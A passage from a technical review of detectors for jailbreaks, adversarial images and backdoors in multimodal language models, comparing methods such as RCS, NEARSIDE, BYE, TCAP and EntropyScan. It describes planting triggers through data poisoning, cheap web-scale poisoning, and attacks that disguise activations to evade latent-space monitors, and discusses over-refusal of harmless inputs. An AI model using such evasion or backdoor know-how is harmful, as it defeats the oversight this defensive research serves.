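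The detector that Hua and colleagues built for this test, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), uses known attacks as well as harmless inputs. It first reduces the 4,096 coordinates of an activation to 256 with a small trained network, and then applies the contrastive scores described earlier. Training the network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{dataset}} + 5\,L_{\text{sep}}, \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = \max\left(0,\ m - \lVert \mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{malicious}}\rVert\right)$$

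The first term pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart if they are closer than a set margin. The second pushes the average harmless input away from the average malicious one. If the margin $m$ is 10 and the averages are 6 apart, the penalty is 4, and it is zero once they are 10 apart.

RCS trains its projection partly to tell datasets apart, even though dataset differences are the main problem. The argument for this is that harmless inputs vary so much that a single cluster holding all of them would be wide enough to include attacks. The results support using both the dataset term and the separation term. At layer 16 of LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version of RCS had an AUC of about 0.99 with both terms, 0.92 without the dataset term and 0.91 without the separation term. With no projection, the AUC was 0.95, so a projection trained on only one of the terms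 was worse than none.

RCS did better than the earlier detectors on all three models. The table gives the AUC, with the false positive rate in brackets. For RCS, each figure is an average over 20 training runs at whichever of three preselected layers had the highest AUC:

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCS, Mahalanobis | 0.986 (15.2%) | 0.981 (24.2%) | 0.962 (17.0%) |
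| RCS, nearest neighbours | 0.977 (10.1%) | 0.963 (17.8%) | 0.930 (21.6%) |
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 (16.8%) | 0.799 (37.3%) | 0.759 (57.1%) |
| GradSafe | 0.754 (64.9%) | 0.720 (44.7%) | 0.802 (54.7%) |

JailDAM doesn't use the protected model's activations, so it has one set of results for all models. Its AUC was 0.789, and it caught 70.6% of attacks with a false positive rate of 27.1%. Both versions of RCS caught at least 94% of attacks on every model.

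HiddenDetect's AUC on LLaVA was higher on the new test than on the JailDAM test (0.901 versus 0.805), while JailDAM's was lower (0.789 versus 0.955). This would be expected if the JailDAM test mainly measured familiarity with MM-Vet v2, since HiddenDetect never had that advantage. HiddenDetect's developers also created FigTxt, on which it had done well in their own tests.

RCS still has trouble with unfamiliar harmless inputs. Hua and colleagues set the detection threshold on examples held back from the training data, and the detector then flagged between one in ten and one in four harmless inputs from new datasets. Users would notice if a chatbot refused one in ten ordinary requests, though Hua and colleagues describe this rate as low.

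RCS also has trouble with attacks that are unlike its training examples, and it failed almost completely on gradually escalating conversations. In the main test, it succeeded on attacks that were new to it but shared features with known ones. FigStep images, for example, contain written requests on subjects similar to those of many requests in the training data. Hua and colleagues cite a text-only study that found that probes relied on trigger words and superficial language patterns.

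### How much do the activations add?

Hua and colleagues claim their results prove that access to the protected model's activations is essential. Their evidence is that simple classifiers on FLAVA's vectors had AUCs of only about 0.6 on the harder test, compared with 0.986 for RCS on LLaVA's activations.

This comparison isn't fair to FLAVA, because they tried only logistic regression and clustering on its vectors, not the trained projection that RCS uses. Their modified version of JailDAM gives a better comparison. They trained a second autoencoder on known attacks and scored each input by the difference between the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors. This raised JailDAM's AUC from 0.789 to 0.915 with CLIP's vectors alone. Most of the improvement from JailDAM to RCS therefore came from using known attacks, and the rest came from LLaVA's activations, the trained projection, or both.

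Activations still seem to help. An increase in AUC from 0.915 to 0.986 is large, and activations may show how a model interprets an input more clearly than the original text and pictures do. The added computing time is also small. RCS adds 4% to 5.5% to the time LLaVA takes to process an input before it starts writing. Liang and colleagues measured 0.25 seconds per input for their detector on LLaVA, compared with 15 seconds for JailGuard, which alters the input several times and compares the model's replies.

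To measure the value of activations properly, researchers would have to apply the same projection and contrastive score to both kinds of vector. They could then repeat the test with activations from a version of the language model without safety training. If the AUC barely changed, the detector would be recognising harmful subjects rather than the model's response to them.

### Images with small changes to the pixels

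In some jailbreaks, an attacker with access to the model's weights calculates small changes to an image's pixels that make a harmful reply more likely. A common limit is 16 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. The result may still look like an ordinary photograph of a street, so a filter that checks what the image shows would find nothing wrong.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, built a detector for these images called NEARSIDE. It reads the last input token at the language model's final layer. For each training pair, they ran the original and altered versions of an image through the model and subtracted one activation from the other. The average difference is what they call the attacking direction:

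$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{altered}} - h_i^{\text{original}}\right), \qquad s(h) = \frac{h^\top D}{\lVert D\rVert}$$

The score $s$ measures how far an activation lies along that direction. If original images have an average score of 2 and altered ones have an average of 6, the threshold is 4. NEARSIDE is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the average activations for altered and original images. Unlike a Mahalanobis detector, it does not account for directions in which normal activations vary a lot.

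To train and test NEARSIDE, Huang and colleagues created a dataset of 4,000 samples, each with an original and an altered image. Half of the samples target LLaVA and half target MiniGPT-4, another open-weight model. The training and test sets use different photographs and different harmful texts. NEARSIDE was 83.1% accurate on LLaVA and 93.5% accurate on MiniGPT-4, and it took 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA.

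These numbers are lower than those for the jailbreak detectors, but the experiment is better designed in one respect. Both images in a pair come from the same photograph and go with the same query, so NEARSIDE can't succeed by recognising a dataset or a harmful question. Liang and colleagues report AUCs of 1.000 for two jailbreak methods that alter pixels, but their altered images came with harmful questions and their normal images with harmless ones, so their detector may have responded to the questions alone.

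It is less clear whether NEARSIDE detects the altered pixels themselves. Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if two other models judged the reply to the original image harmless and the reply to the altered image harmful. The final-layer activation at the last input token determines the first word of the reply, so the attacking direction may partly measure what the model is about to write. This could be an advantage in practice, since successful attacks matter most. But the test can't show whether NEARSIDE detects failed attacks or flags images with harmless alterations, such as random noise of the same size.

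An accuracy of 83.1% is also too low for an automatic filter when attacks are rare, since nearly all the alarms would be false.

Another approach is to look for the alteration in the vision encoder, before the language model processes the image. CLIP gives matching images and texts similar vectors, and *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports that pixel changes severely disrupt this match. In the paper's account, an attack moves the image's vector in directions outside the subspace spanned by the vectors for clean texts. Projecting the image's vector back onto that subspace removes this part of the damage. The method repairs the vector and doesn't detect attacks, but the size of the removed part might work as an anomaly score if it were consistently smaller for clean images.

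*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP directly to detect attacks, by measuring how similar an image is to a set of chosen text prompts. For some prompts, clean and altered images had clearly different similarity scores under most types of attack. The hardest attacks to detect were DeepFool and CW, which both search for especially small changes. All of these attacks aim to make an image classifier mislabel a picture. An attack on a multimodal language model has to make the model give a particular kind of reply, and may change CLIP's vectors differently.

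Detectors that don't read activations have had mixed results on altered images. When Liang and colleagues tested one pixel-based attack, MirrorCheck had an AUC of 0.93 on LLaVA but only 0.36 on Qwen2.5-VL. CIDER, which uses a denoising model, showed the opposite pattern, with 0.35 on LLaVA and 0.84 on Qwen. HiddenDetect had 0.99 on LLaVA and 0.74 on Qwen. An operator would therefore need to test a detector on the specific model it will protect. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't anticipate attackers who adapt their inputs to a detector that reads activations, and detection rates could be much lower against such attackers.

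## Can representations reveal poisoned training data or a backdoored model?

An attacker who can alter a model's training data can plant a backdoor, for example by adding a small black square (the trigger) to some photographs and pairing each of them with a chosen reply (the target). This is called data poisoning, and unlike most contamination, it is deliberate. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a target, which gives a detector a pattern to look for, while a leaked test question looks like any other question.

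An investigator may want to find the poisoned examples in a dataset, flag a triggered input while the model is running, or judge whether a model has a backdoor at all. Methods for finding poisoned examples have the best results, because the dataset contains many examples of the trigger. Judging whether a model has a backdoor is the hardest task, because the investigator may have no input that activates it. Almost all the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted in small open models.

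### The early methods

Two methods from 2018 introduced the main ideas, both for image classifiers. Tran, Li and Madry, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, took all the training images with one label and found the direction in which their activations vary most (the top singular direction, $v$). Each image's score is its squared distance from the mean $\mu$ along that direction:

$$s_i = \left((h_i-\mu)^\top v\right)^2$$

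Suppose 50 of 1,000 images labelled "dog" are poisoned, and the trigger moves their activations by 10 units. This moves the mean by 0.5. Each image's score is its squared distance from the new mean, so a typical clean image scores 0.25 and a poisoned one scores 90.25. The method then removes the images with the highest scores.

This works only if the poisoned images cause enough variance to determine the top direction. Here they add a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75. If only one image in 10,000 were poisoned, the added variance would be about 0.01, and ordinary differences between dogs would determine the top direction instead.

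Activation clustering splits the activations for each label into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. It can mistakenly flag a label with no poisoned examples if that label covers two kinds of picture, such as dogs indoors and dogs in snow.

### Sparse neighbourhoods in image-text data

Both methods sort examples by label, but CLIP, the type of encoder in LLaVA, is trained on data with captions instead of labels. Attacks on CLIP also require much less poisoned data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough, whereas attacks on classifiers generally require 1% to 10%. An attacker could poison 0.01% of some web-scale datasets by buying expired web domains for about $10.

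Their detector first trains a CLIP model on the untrusted data. It then draws random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs and measures how isolated each image is within its batch. One score is the distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, described earlier, with $k=16$. Another compares that distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{r_k(q)}{r_k(o)}$$

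If an image's 16th-nearest neighbour is 0.9 away and each of its neighbours has its own 16th-nearest neighbour 0.3 away, the ratio is 3. An image in an evenly filled region has a ratio of about 1.

Poisoned images lie close to one another because they share a trigger, but random batches separate them. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image's neighbours in the batch are nearly always clean and far away.

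Huang and colleagues tested this on CC3M, a set of captioned web images of which 2.3 million were still available. They used two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Some of the results are:

| Encoder and attack | Poisoning rate | Neighbour distance, AUC | Density ratio, AUC | Density ratio, false positive rate when it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, small patch | 0.01% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.25% |
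| ResNet, faint picture over the whole image | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.03% |
| ResNet, patch with captions unchanged | 0.07% | 0.968 | 0.971 | 11.2% |
| ViT, small patch | 0.1% | 0.985 | 0.964 | 22.9% |
| ViT, faint picture over the whole image | 0.1% | 0.997 | 0.884 | 62.7% |
| ViT, patch with captions unchanged | 0.07% | 0.692 | 0.715 | 79.1% |

The attack that is hardest to detect adds the trigger only to images whose captions already mention the target, here a banana. These images probably stay near ordinary pictures of bananas, so they are less isolated. Detection failed on ViT, but this matters less because the attack itself worked only 19% of the time. Detection was generally better with ResNet, and Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet to clean the data even when the final model uses a different encoder.

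False positives do much less harm when filtering training data than in a run-time alarm. At 0.01% poisoning, about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs are poisoned. At the rates in the first row, the detector would flag about 220 of them along with some 5,700 clean pairs, so under 4% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. But a developer can discard all of the roughly 6,000 flagged pairs with little loss, because they make up only about 0.3% of the data.

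Huang and colleagues went much further and discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a close variant of the density ratio, then retrained the ResNet version from scratch. The attack success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks, and to 9.6% and 15.0% for the other two. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one percentage point, from a baseline of only about 17%.

The scoring takes 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. Training the first model takes about 100 GPU-hours, and retraining on the cleaned data takes about the same. A developer who has already trained a model on the data only needs to do the scoring and retraining.

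The detector also found a group of similar images in CC3M that nobody is known to have planted. The dataset contains 798 of them, all with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from their own model and from a public one. When they pasted it onto other photographs, the models chose the cake caption 92% and 99% of the time. They conclude that the repeated images had created an accidental backdoor.

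That conclusion needs a better control. The search for the trigger started from a picture of the cake, and a model could reasonably match a photograph with a cake pasted on it to a caption about a cake. Repeating the search for a great white shark gave success rates of only 45% and 13%, but those searches started from random noise. Starting from a picture of a shark would have been a fairer comparison.

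### Attention that collapses onto the trigger

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a customer could upload poisoned examples. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BYE, a method for removing those examples. It uses the model's attention weights, which are computed from the activations and determine how much information each position takes from the others. The idea is that a backdoored model puts most of its attention weight on the trigger and very little on the rest of the picture.

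1. Fine-tune the model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the tuned model. At each layer, record how the first answer token spreads its attention over the image tokens.
3. Compute the entropy of that spread, which is low when the attention is concentrated.
4. Fit two bell curves to the entropies at each layer. Keep the layer if the gap between the two means is at least twice $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the widths of the curves.
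5. Average each example's entropy over the layers kept, split the examples into two groups again, and discard the group with the lower entropy.
6. Fine-tune the original model on what remains.

In LLaVA-1.5, attention spread evenly over all 576 image tokens has an entropy of 6.36. If four tokens get 90% of the attention and the others share the rest, the entropy is 2.21.

Rong and colleagues added a black square to 10% of the training images in four datasets of 6,000 to 10,000 examples. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B:

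| Dataset | LLaVA, poison caught | LLaVA, attack success before and after | InternVL, poison caught | InternVL, attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 94.7% | 97.3% → 0.05% | 97.9% | 97.1% → 9.0% |
| IconQA | 86.4% | 87.9% → 0% | 91.0% | 92.1% → 6.9% |
| Flickr30k captions | 80.3% | 82.8% → 1.4% | 82.0% | 76.6% → 12.4% |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.4% | 99.9% → 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% → 7.2% |

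Between 92% and 99.9% of the discarded examples were poisoned. On ScienceQA with LLaVA, this works out to about 7 clean examples lost out of 5,600. The method requires moderate compute, with two rounds of fine-tuning and one pass through the data. Rong and colleagues fine-tuned on four RTX 4090 cards.

The number of poisoned examples BYE misses doesn't predict how often the attack still works. On RSVQA with InternVL, BYE missed only about 2 of 1,000 poisoned examples, yet the attack worked 7.2% of the time. On the Flickr30k captions with LLaVA, it missed nearly 200, and the attack worked 1.4% of the time.

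BYE's performance at other poisoning rates is also unclear, since the experiments use 10% throughout. If only 6 of ScienceQA's 6,218 training examples were poisoned, they might be too few to form a separate bell curve. The experiments don't test BYE on a clean dataset either. A clean dataset's entropies might form two groups for a reason unrelated to poisoning, such as a mixture of questions about one small object and questions about a whole scene. BYE would then discard harmless examples and falsely suggest an attack.

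Some triggers don't concentrate attention. When the trigger was several patches scattered over an image, the share of BYE's alarms that were correct fell from 98.8% to 78.8%, although BYE still caught 88.6% of the poisoned examples. A faint picture blended over the whole image should be even harder to detect because, as *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) points out, the model has to attend to the whole image to recognise it. If all the attention is on the trigger, its entropy can be at most 1.39 when the trigger covers four tokens, but can reach 6.36 when it covers all 576. *TCAP* also reports that BYE does worse on newer models.

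TCAP measures how each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, divides its attention between the system instructions, the image and the user's question. In a few heads in the deeper layers, a trigger sharply shifts attention from the instructions to the image or the reverse. TCAP finds these heads by checking whether a small group of examples stands apart from the rest in how much attention the head gives to the instructions. It then combines the heads' votes on each example. The method doesn't depend on where the trigger is in the image, and it can also work for triggers in text.

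### Catching a trigger at run time

Cleaning the training data doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, and it doesn't remove backdoors in a model's code. Briglia and colleagues study code backdoors using the detector described earlier, an isolation forest fitted to the layer-to-layer cosine similarities of clean inputs.

| Task and model | Features | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Alarms cleared by removing or correcting the suspect word |
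|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image retrieval, BLIP | 12 | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% | 87.8% |
| Refusing ordinary questions, Qwen3-VL | 108 | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% | 98.2% |

The false positive rates differ mostly because Briglia and colleagues set BLIP's threshold to flag 10% of clean inputs. Even at the lower rate, most alarms would be false if triggered inputs were rare.

The last column shows how an investigator could follow up an alarm. The system finds the word that contributed most to the alarm, removes or corrects it, and scores the input again. On Qwen3-VL, it picked out the trigger, the word "image" or "images", in 499 of 500 cases. Seeing the same word behind many alarms would give an investigator good reason to suspect a backdoor.

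The clean Qwen3-VL questions did not contain the trigger word, so the detector could be responding partly to the word itself. Running the triggered questions through an untampered copy of the model would test this. If the detector did not flag them there, its alarms on the tampered model would have to come from the tampering.

The alternative to such a detector is reading the code, which seems very unreliable. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine learning practitioners the relevant files, and nobody raised a security concern. After they were warned that there might be a backdoor, one person found it in the Qwen3-VL file and nobody found it in the BLIP file.

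*BackdoorIDS* (2026) looks for images containing a backdoor trigger by gradually masking each image and tracking the vision encoder's output vector. While the trigger is visible, it dominates the output, so the vector hardly changes. Once the mask covers the trigger, the vector changes sharply. A clean image's vector changes more evenly, so the vectors from its masked versions form one cluster, while those from a triggered image split into several. This test needs no clean reference set, but the encoder has to process each image many times.

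Work on text-only models suggests that labelled examples don't guarantee better results. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called hidden state forensics. It compares normal and abnormal inputs to find the layers whose average activations differ most in direction, then trains a small classifier on how strongly the neurons in those layers respond and how many are active. Average accuracy was 97.4% for jailbreaks, 92.0% for backdoors and 82.7% for hallucinations.

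The backdoor result of 92.0% is no better than Briglia and colleagues' detection rates, even though this classifier was trained on examples of triggered inputs. The backdoors and measures differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. A defender who already had triggered inputs would know about the backdoor, so the 92.0% is weak evidence of how well the classifier would find an unknown one.

### Judging a whole model

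A run-time detector can miss a backdoor until someone triggers it. In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to find backdoors before that happens, using only clean inputs. They assume that planting a backdoor also disturbs how a model processes ordinary images.

They run the same small set of clean images through the suspect model and the original developer's official version. In the language model's first layer, they measure how the last token distributes its attention over the image, using Tsallis entropy:

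$$H_q(p) = \frac{1}{q-1}\left(1-\sum_j p_j^{\,q}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of attention on image token $j$ and $q$ is a constant. With $q=2$, attention spread evenly over four tokens gives 0.75, and over 576 tokens it gives 0.998.

EntropyScan then expresses each entropy in standard deviations from the official model's mean and measures its distance from that model's median. It uses these distances to compute an AUC, the chance that a random image deviates more in the suspect model than in the official one. Two identical models have an AUC of 0.5, and EntropyScan reports a backdoor when the AUC is 0.8 or above. If the entropies follow bell curves of equal width, the suspect model's average must differ from the official model's by about 1.7 standard deviations to reach that threshold.

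Across two model types (LLaVA and Otter) and three attacks, the average F1 score was 98.5%, and checking a model took 4.4 seconds on four V100 GPUs. These results depend on which clean models Ge and colleagues used for comparison, because the test measures how much a model differs from the official release, and harmless fine-tuning also changes a model. Fine-tuning LLaVA on X-rays, for example, might shift its attention to ordinary photographs by 1.7 standard deviations without any backdoor. A convincing evaluation would include clean models fine-tuned as much as the backdoored ones, on equally unusual data.

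### Unusual reasons rather than unusual inputs

All these detectors look for statistical anomalies, which may have nothing to do with tampering. In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed a more ambitious approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. It aims to flag an output when the model produced it for an unusual internal reason, even if the input and output look normal.

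Suppose a model watches a vault through a camera and reports that a diamond is still there. Normally it reports this because the diamond is in view. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the model gives the same report for a different reason. A proposed way to detect this is to find an explanation for the model's answers on a set of trusted cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for a new answer. An unfamiliar scanned invoice could then pass without an alarm, provided the model read it in the usual way.

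Nobody can yet write such explanations for a large language model, so experiments have mostly used distances between activations instead. In 2024, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI tested distance-based detectors on text models they had trained to give wrong answers when a particular name appeared in the prompt. The detectors worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. Even when a detector succeeds, it may be responding to the unfamiliar name rather than to the change in how the model reaches its answer. Briglia and colleagues' test on Qwen3-VL has the same ambiguity.

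### Does tampering leave an outlier?

Detectors that learn what is normal need a clean reference, which is harder to obtain in practice than in the experiments. Briglia and colleagues fitted and calibrated theirs on inputs without the trigger, but a real defender doesn't know the trigger. A rare symbol would hardly ever appear in the defender's sample, but a trigger like the word "image" easily could, since people use it in questions about images. The detector would then learn to treat the backdoor's effect as normal, although the defender might notice that the model kept refusing harmless questions.

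EntropyScan needs a clean reference model, so it can't help if the official release has the backdoor. The methods that clean datasets don't need a reference model, but they assume poisoned examples look a certain way. TCAP treats the smaller group as suspicious, so it could pick the wrong group if a customer poisoned most of a dataset. BYE discards the lower-entropy group, whatever its size.

Huang and colleagues tested how the poisoning rate affects their scores, using the patch trigger:

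| Poisoning rate | Neighbour distance, AUC | Density ratio, AUC | Local dimensionality, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.012 |
| 10%, with $k=256$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Local dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. At the lowest poisoning rate, nearly all poisoned images score higher than clean ones, but at rates of 1% and above they score lower. A defender who didn't know the rate wouldn't know whether to discard the images with high scores or those with low scores.

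The density ratio fails when 10% of the data is poisoned, partly because a batch then contains about 205 poisoned images, so a poisoned image can have 16 close neighbours that are also poisoned. That can't be the only cause, because a batch at 5% also has enough poisoned images (about 100) for this to happen, and the ratio still works almost perfectly. Using 256 neighbours solves the problem. Poisoning 10% of a web-scale dataset would be extremely expensive, but a customer who supplies the fine-tuning data can poison as much of it as they like.

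An attacker may also try to make the backdoor look normal. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls the training and penalises the model whenever poisoned images have a high density ratio. The detector's AUC was still 1.000. They argue that an attacker can't make an image look normal in every possible random batch. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one trigger and one form of penalty.

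Attacks on detectors for text models have been much more successful. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, optimised attacks to produce ordinary-looking activations. They could often cut the share of attacks caught by a harmfulness probe from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. Detectors that look for unusual activations were vulnerable too. On a harder task, writing database queries, disguising the activations made the model perform worse. Briglia and colleagues expect that an attacker could weaken their detector in a similar way, by spreading the change over several layers so that no single step stands out.

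## Does a detector built on text work on images, and the reverse?

The same method for building a detector often works on both text and images if the detector is refitted for each. There is good evidence that some directions in a model's activation space influence refusals of both text and image inputs. It is much less clear whether a classifier fitted to text works on images without refitting, or the reverse, because the main experiments don't test this directly. Nearly all the evidence concerns attacks rather than training exposure, and most of it comes from open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

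### Four kinds of transfer

A claim that a detector "works on both" could mean any of four things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Shared direction | A direction found in text also separates harmful from harmless images, or changes how the model responds to them |
| Same classifier | A classifier fitted to text ranks harmful images above harmless ones, with no refitting |
| Same threshold | The cut-off chosen on text gives a similar false positive rate on images |
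| Same recipe | The procedure works on images once someone refits it to images |

Suppose harmless text has an average activation of (0, 0) and harmful text has an average of (3, 3). A linear probe fitted to text might add the two coordinates and flag any total above 3. Now suppose using images instead of text adds 6 to the first coordinate, so harmless images average (6, 0), a total of 6, and harmful ones average (9, 3), a total of 12. The probe still ranks harmful images higher, so its direction still works, but its threshold is now too low. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, a threshold of 3 flags about 98% of harmless images, and the operator would need to raise it to about 9.

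If harmful images instead averaged (3, 3), their total would be 6, the same as for harmless images. The text probe would then do no better than guessing. A new probe fitted to images could still separate the two groups easily, so the method of training a probe would work on images even though the text probe itself would not.

### The gap between text and images

The 6-unit shift in this example is a simple version of the modality gap, the separation between text and image representations. Azov and colleagues plotted the last token's activation in three small models along the two main directions of variation. In all three, text-only inputs and inputs with images occupied different regions. The last position normally holds a text token in both cases, so the gap isn't confined to the image positions.

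Some of this separation may come from differences in content. The harmless images came from visual question benchmarks, while much of the harmless text came from general instruction datasets. Plotting the same content as both text and images would show how much of the separation comes from modality.

A single Gaussian fitted to both text and images has its mean in the empty space between the two clusters, so it can rank typical inputs as more anomalous than inputs in that space. Suppose text clusters at (0, 0) and images at (6, 0), with equal numbers of each and a variance of 1 in every direction within each cluster. The overall mean is (3, 0), and the overall horizontal variance is 1 + 9 = 10. A text input at (0, 0), the center of its cluster, then has a Mahalanobis distance of $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$, while an input at (3, 0), three standard deviations from both cluster centers, has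 a distance of 0.

Fitting a separate Gaussian to each modality gives the midpoint a distance of 3 and the typical text input a distance of 0. Hua and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian to each dataset, which has the same effect as long as no dataset mixes the two modalities.

### Do text and image states converge?

Transfer should be easier at layers where a picture and its description produce similar activations. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, search for such layers with a measure they call the U-Score:

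$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i, c_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i, c_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the model's average activation for image $i$ and $c_i$ is its average activation for that image's caption. The score is the average similarity of matching pairs minus the average similarity of mismatched ones. In Molmo-7B, an open image-text model with 28 layers, the score was highest at layers 21 to 25 and peaked at layer 22.

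A high U-Score doesn't mean that the modality gap has closed. The score is 0.2 if matching pairs have an average cosine of 0.9 and mismatched pairs 0.7, but it is also 0.2 if the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, where images and text are much further apart. Molmo-7B generated the captions itself, so they describe what it recognises in each picture. Human-written captions might match its activations less closely.

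*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that middle layers seem to capture interactions between images and text best, while upper layers often emphasise local details or text. Molmo's peak, almost four-fifths of the way through the network, doesn't fit this pattern well. The studies measure different things, and investigators can't assume that the best layer in either one will also work best in another model.

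Training on images may also do little to change how a model represents text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares two multimodal models, Qwen-2.5VL and Pixtral, with text-only counterparts. Each model processed code describing a picture made of shapes, and a probe predicted from its activations how many rectangles or trapeziums the picture contained. The probes did better than chance on both kinds of model, with very similar results. The multimodal models' activations were also no easier to match with vectors from a separate vision encoder than the text-only models' were. Text-only models therefore already represent some visual structure, and image training doesn't seem to add more to how a model represents text. This is a reason to doubt that a probe fitted to text works better on images just because the model has learned to process them.

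There is better evidence that knowledge learned from text carries over to images. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, connected language models to an image encoder and tested whether they could name the broader category of a pictured object, such as "bird" for a robin. The models could do this even when their training on images gave no evidence of the broader categories. When the researchers mismatched images and labels, the models kept this ability only if the images within each category looked alike. Harmful requests can look very different from one another, so a detector trained on text may not carry over to images in the same way.

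Results from CLIP are also weak evidence about what happens inside a language model. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) trains a classifier on CLIP's image vectors and then improves it with CLIP's text vectors. This works because CLIP is trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. LLaVA's training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly require the language model's hidden states for a picture and its caption to match.

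### Refusals of text and images

In 2024, the models that researchers tested refused harmful text much more often than harmful images. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images in seven categories and had another model write a caption for each. They then gave three multimodal models either the image or the caption and asked for a description of its harmful content. These are some of the refusal rates:

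| Category | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, text | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, image | Qwen-VL-Chat, text | Qwen-VL-Chat, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 26.8% | 1.1% | 70.6% | 4.2% |
| Guns | 51.9% | 2.0% | 86.9% | 5.7% |
| Alcohol | 32.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% | 5.5% |

The original language models refused the captions about as often as their multimodal versions did. Training the models to process images therefore mostly preserved their refusals of text but did not extend those refusals to images.

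Xu, Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to poor alignment between the hidden states of images and their captions. At the layers where refusals form, the cosine similarity between an image and its caption was much lower than CLIP's similarity for the same pair. When they added the caption's average activation to every image token, refusals increased, especially at those layers. A model they trained with an extra objective that brought the image and caption states closer together refused 20.7% of the pornographic images and 30.8% of the gun images.

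Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence has several gaps. Cosines from two different models aren't directly comparable, and the comparison lacks the mismatched pairs that the U-Score uses as a baseline. Adding a caption's activation also gives the model the harmful content as text, so the model may be refusing the caption. The retrained model also received a related caption with each image, although it still did better than a baseline when the researchers removed the caption. A refusal isn't always the right response, either. Describing a photograph of a beer is harmless, so 83.3% may be too high for text, rather than 5.5% being too low for images.

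Newer models refuse harmful images more often, but not consistently. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tests ten models and finds that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. When the question was neutral, the models refused 10% to 93% of ordinary harmful images. They refused 61% to 100% of images containing harmful text, probably because they could read it.

Adding an image can also change how a model responds to the same words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful requests without an image but 76.9% with a harmful image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% without an image and between 88% and 99% with one, even when the image was blank. A detector that measures signs of refusal could therefore need a different threshold whenever an image is present, whatever it shows.

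### Directions that work on both

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of a shared direction because it derives its directions from text alone. Adding these directions to the activations of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 made the models refuse more unsafe image inputs. In most layers, they refused unsafe inputs more often than safe ones. But at the layers with the strongest effect, they could also refuse many safe inputs, and lengthening the added vector generally increased these mistaken refusals.

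In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) study requests that are harmful only when combined with their image. For example, a user asks for tips on swapping the components of "this mechanical item", and the picture shows a gun. In a pilot test, a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the danger, but only 53.3% when the image did.

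They calculated a direction at each layer from two sets of inputs:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful text}} - \mu_{\text{risky image-text}}$$

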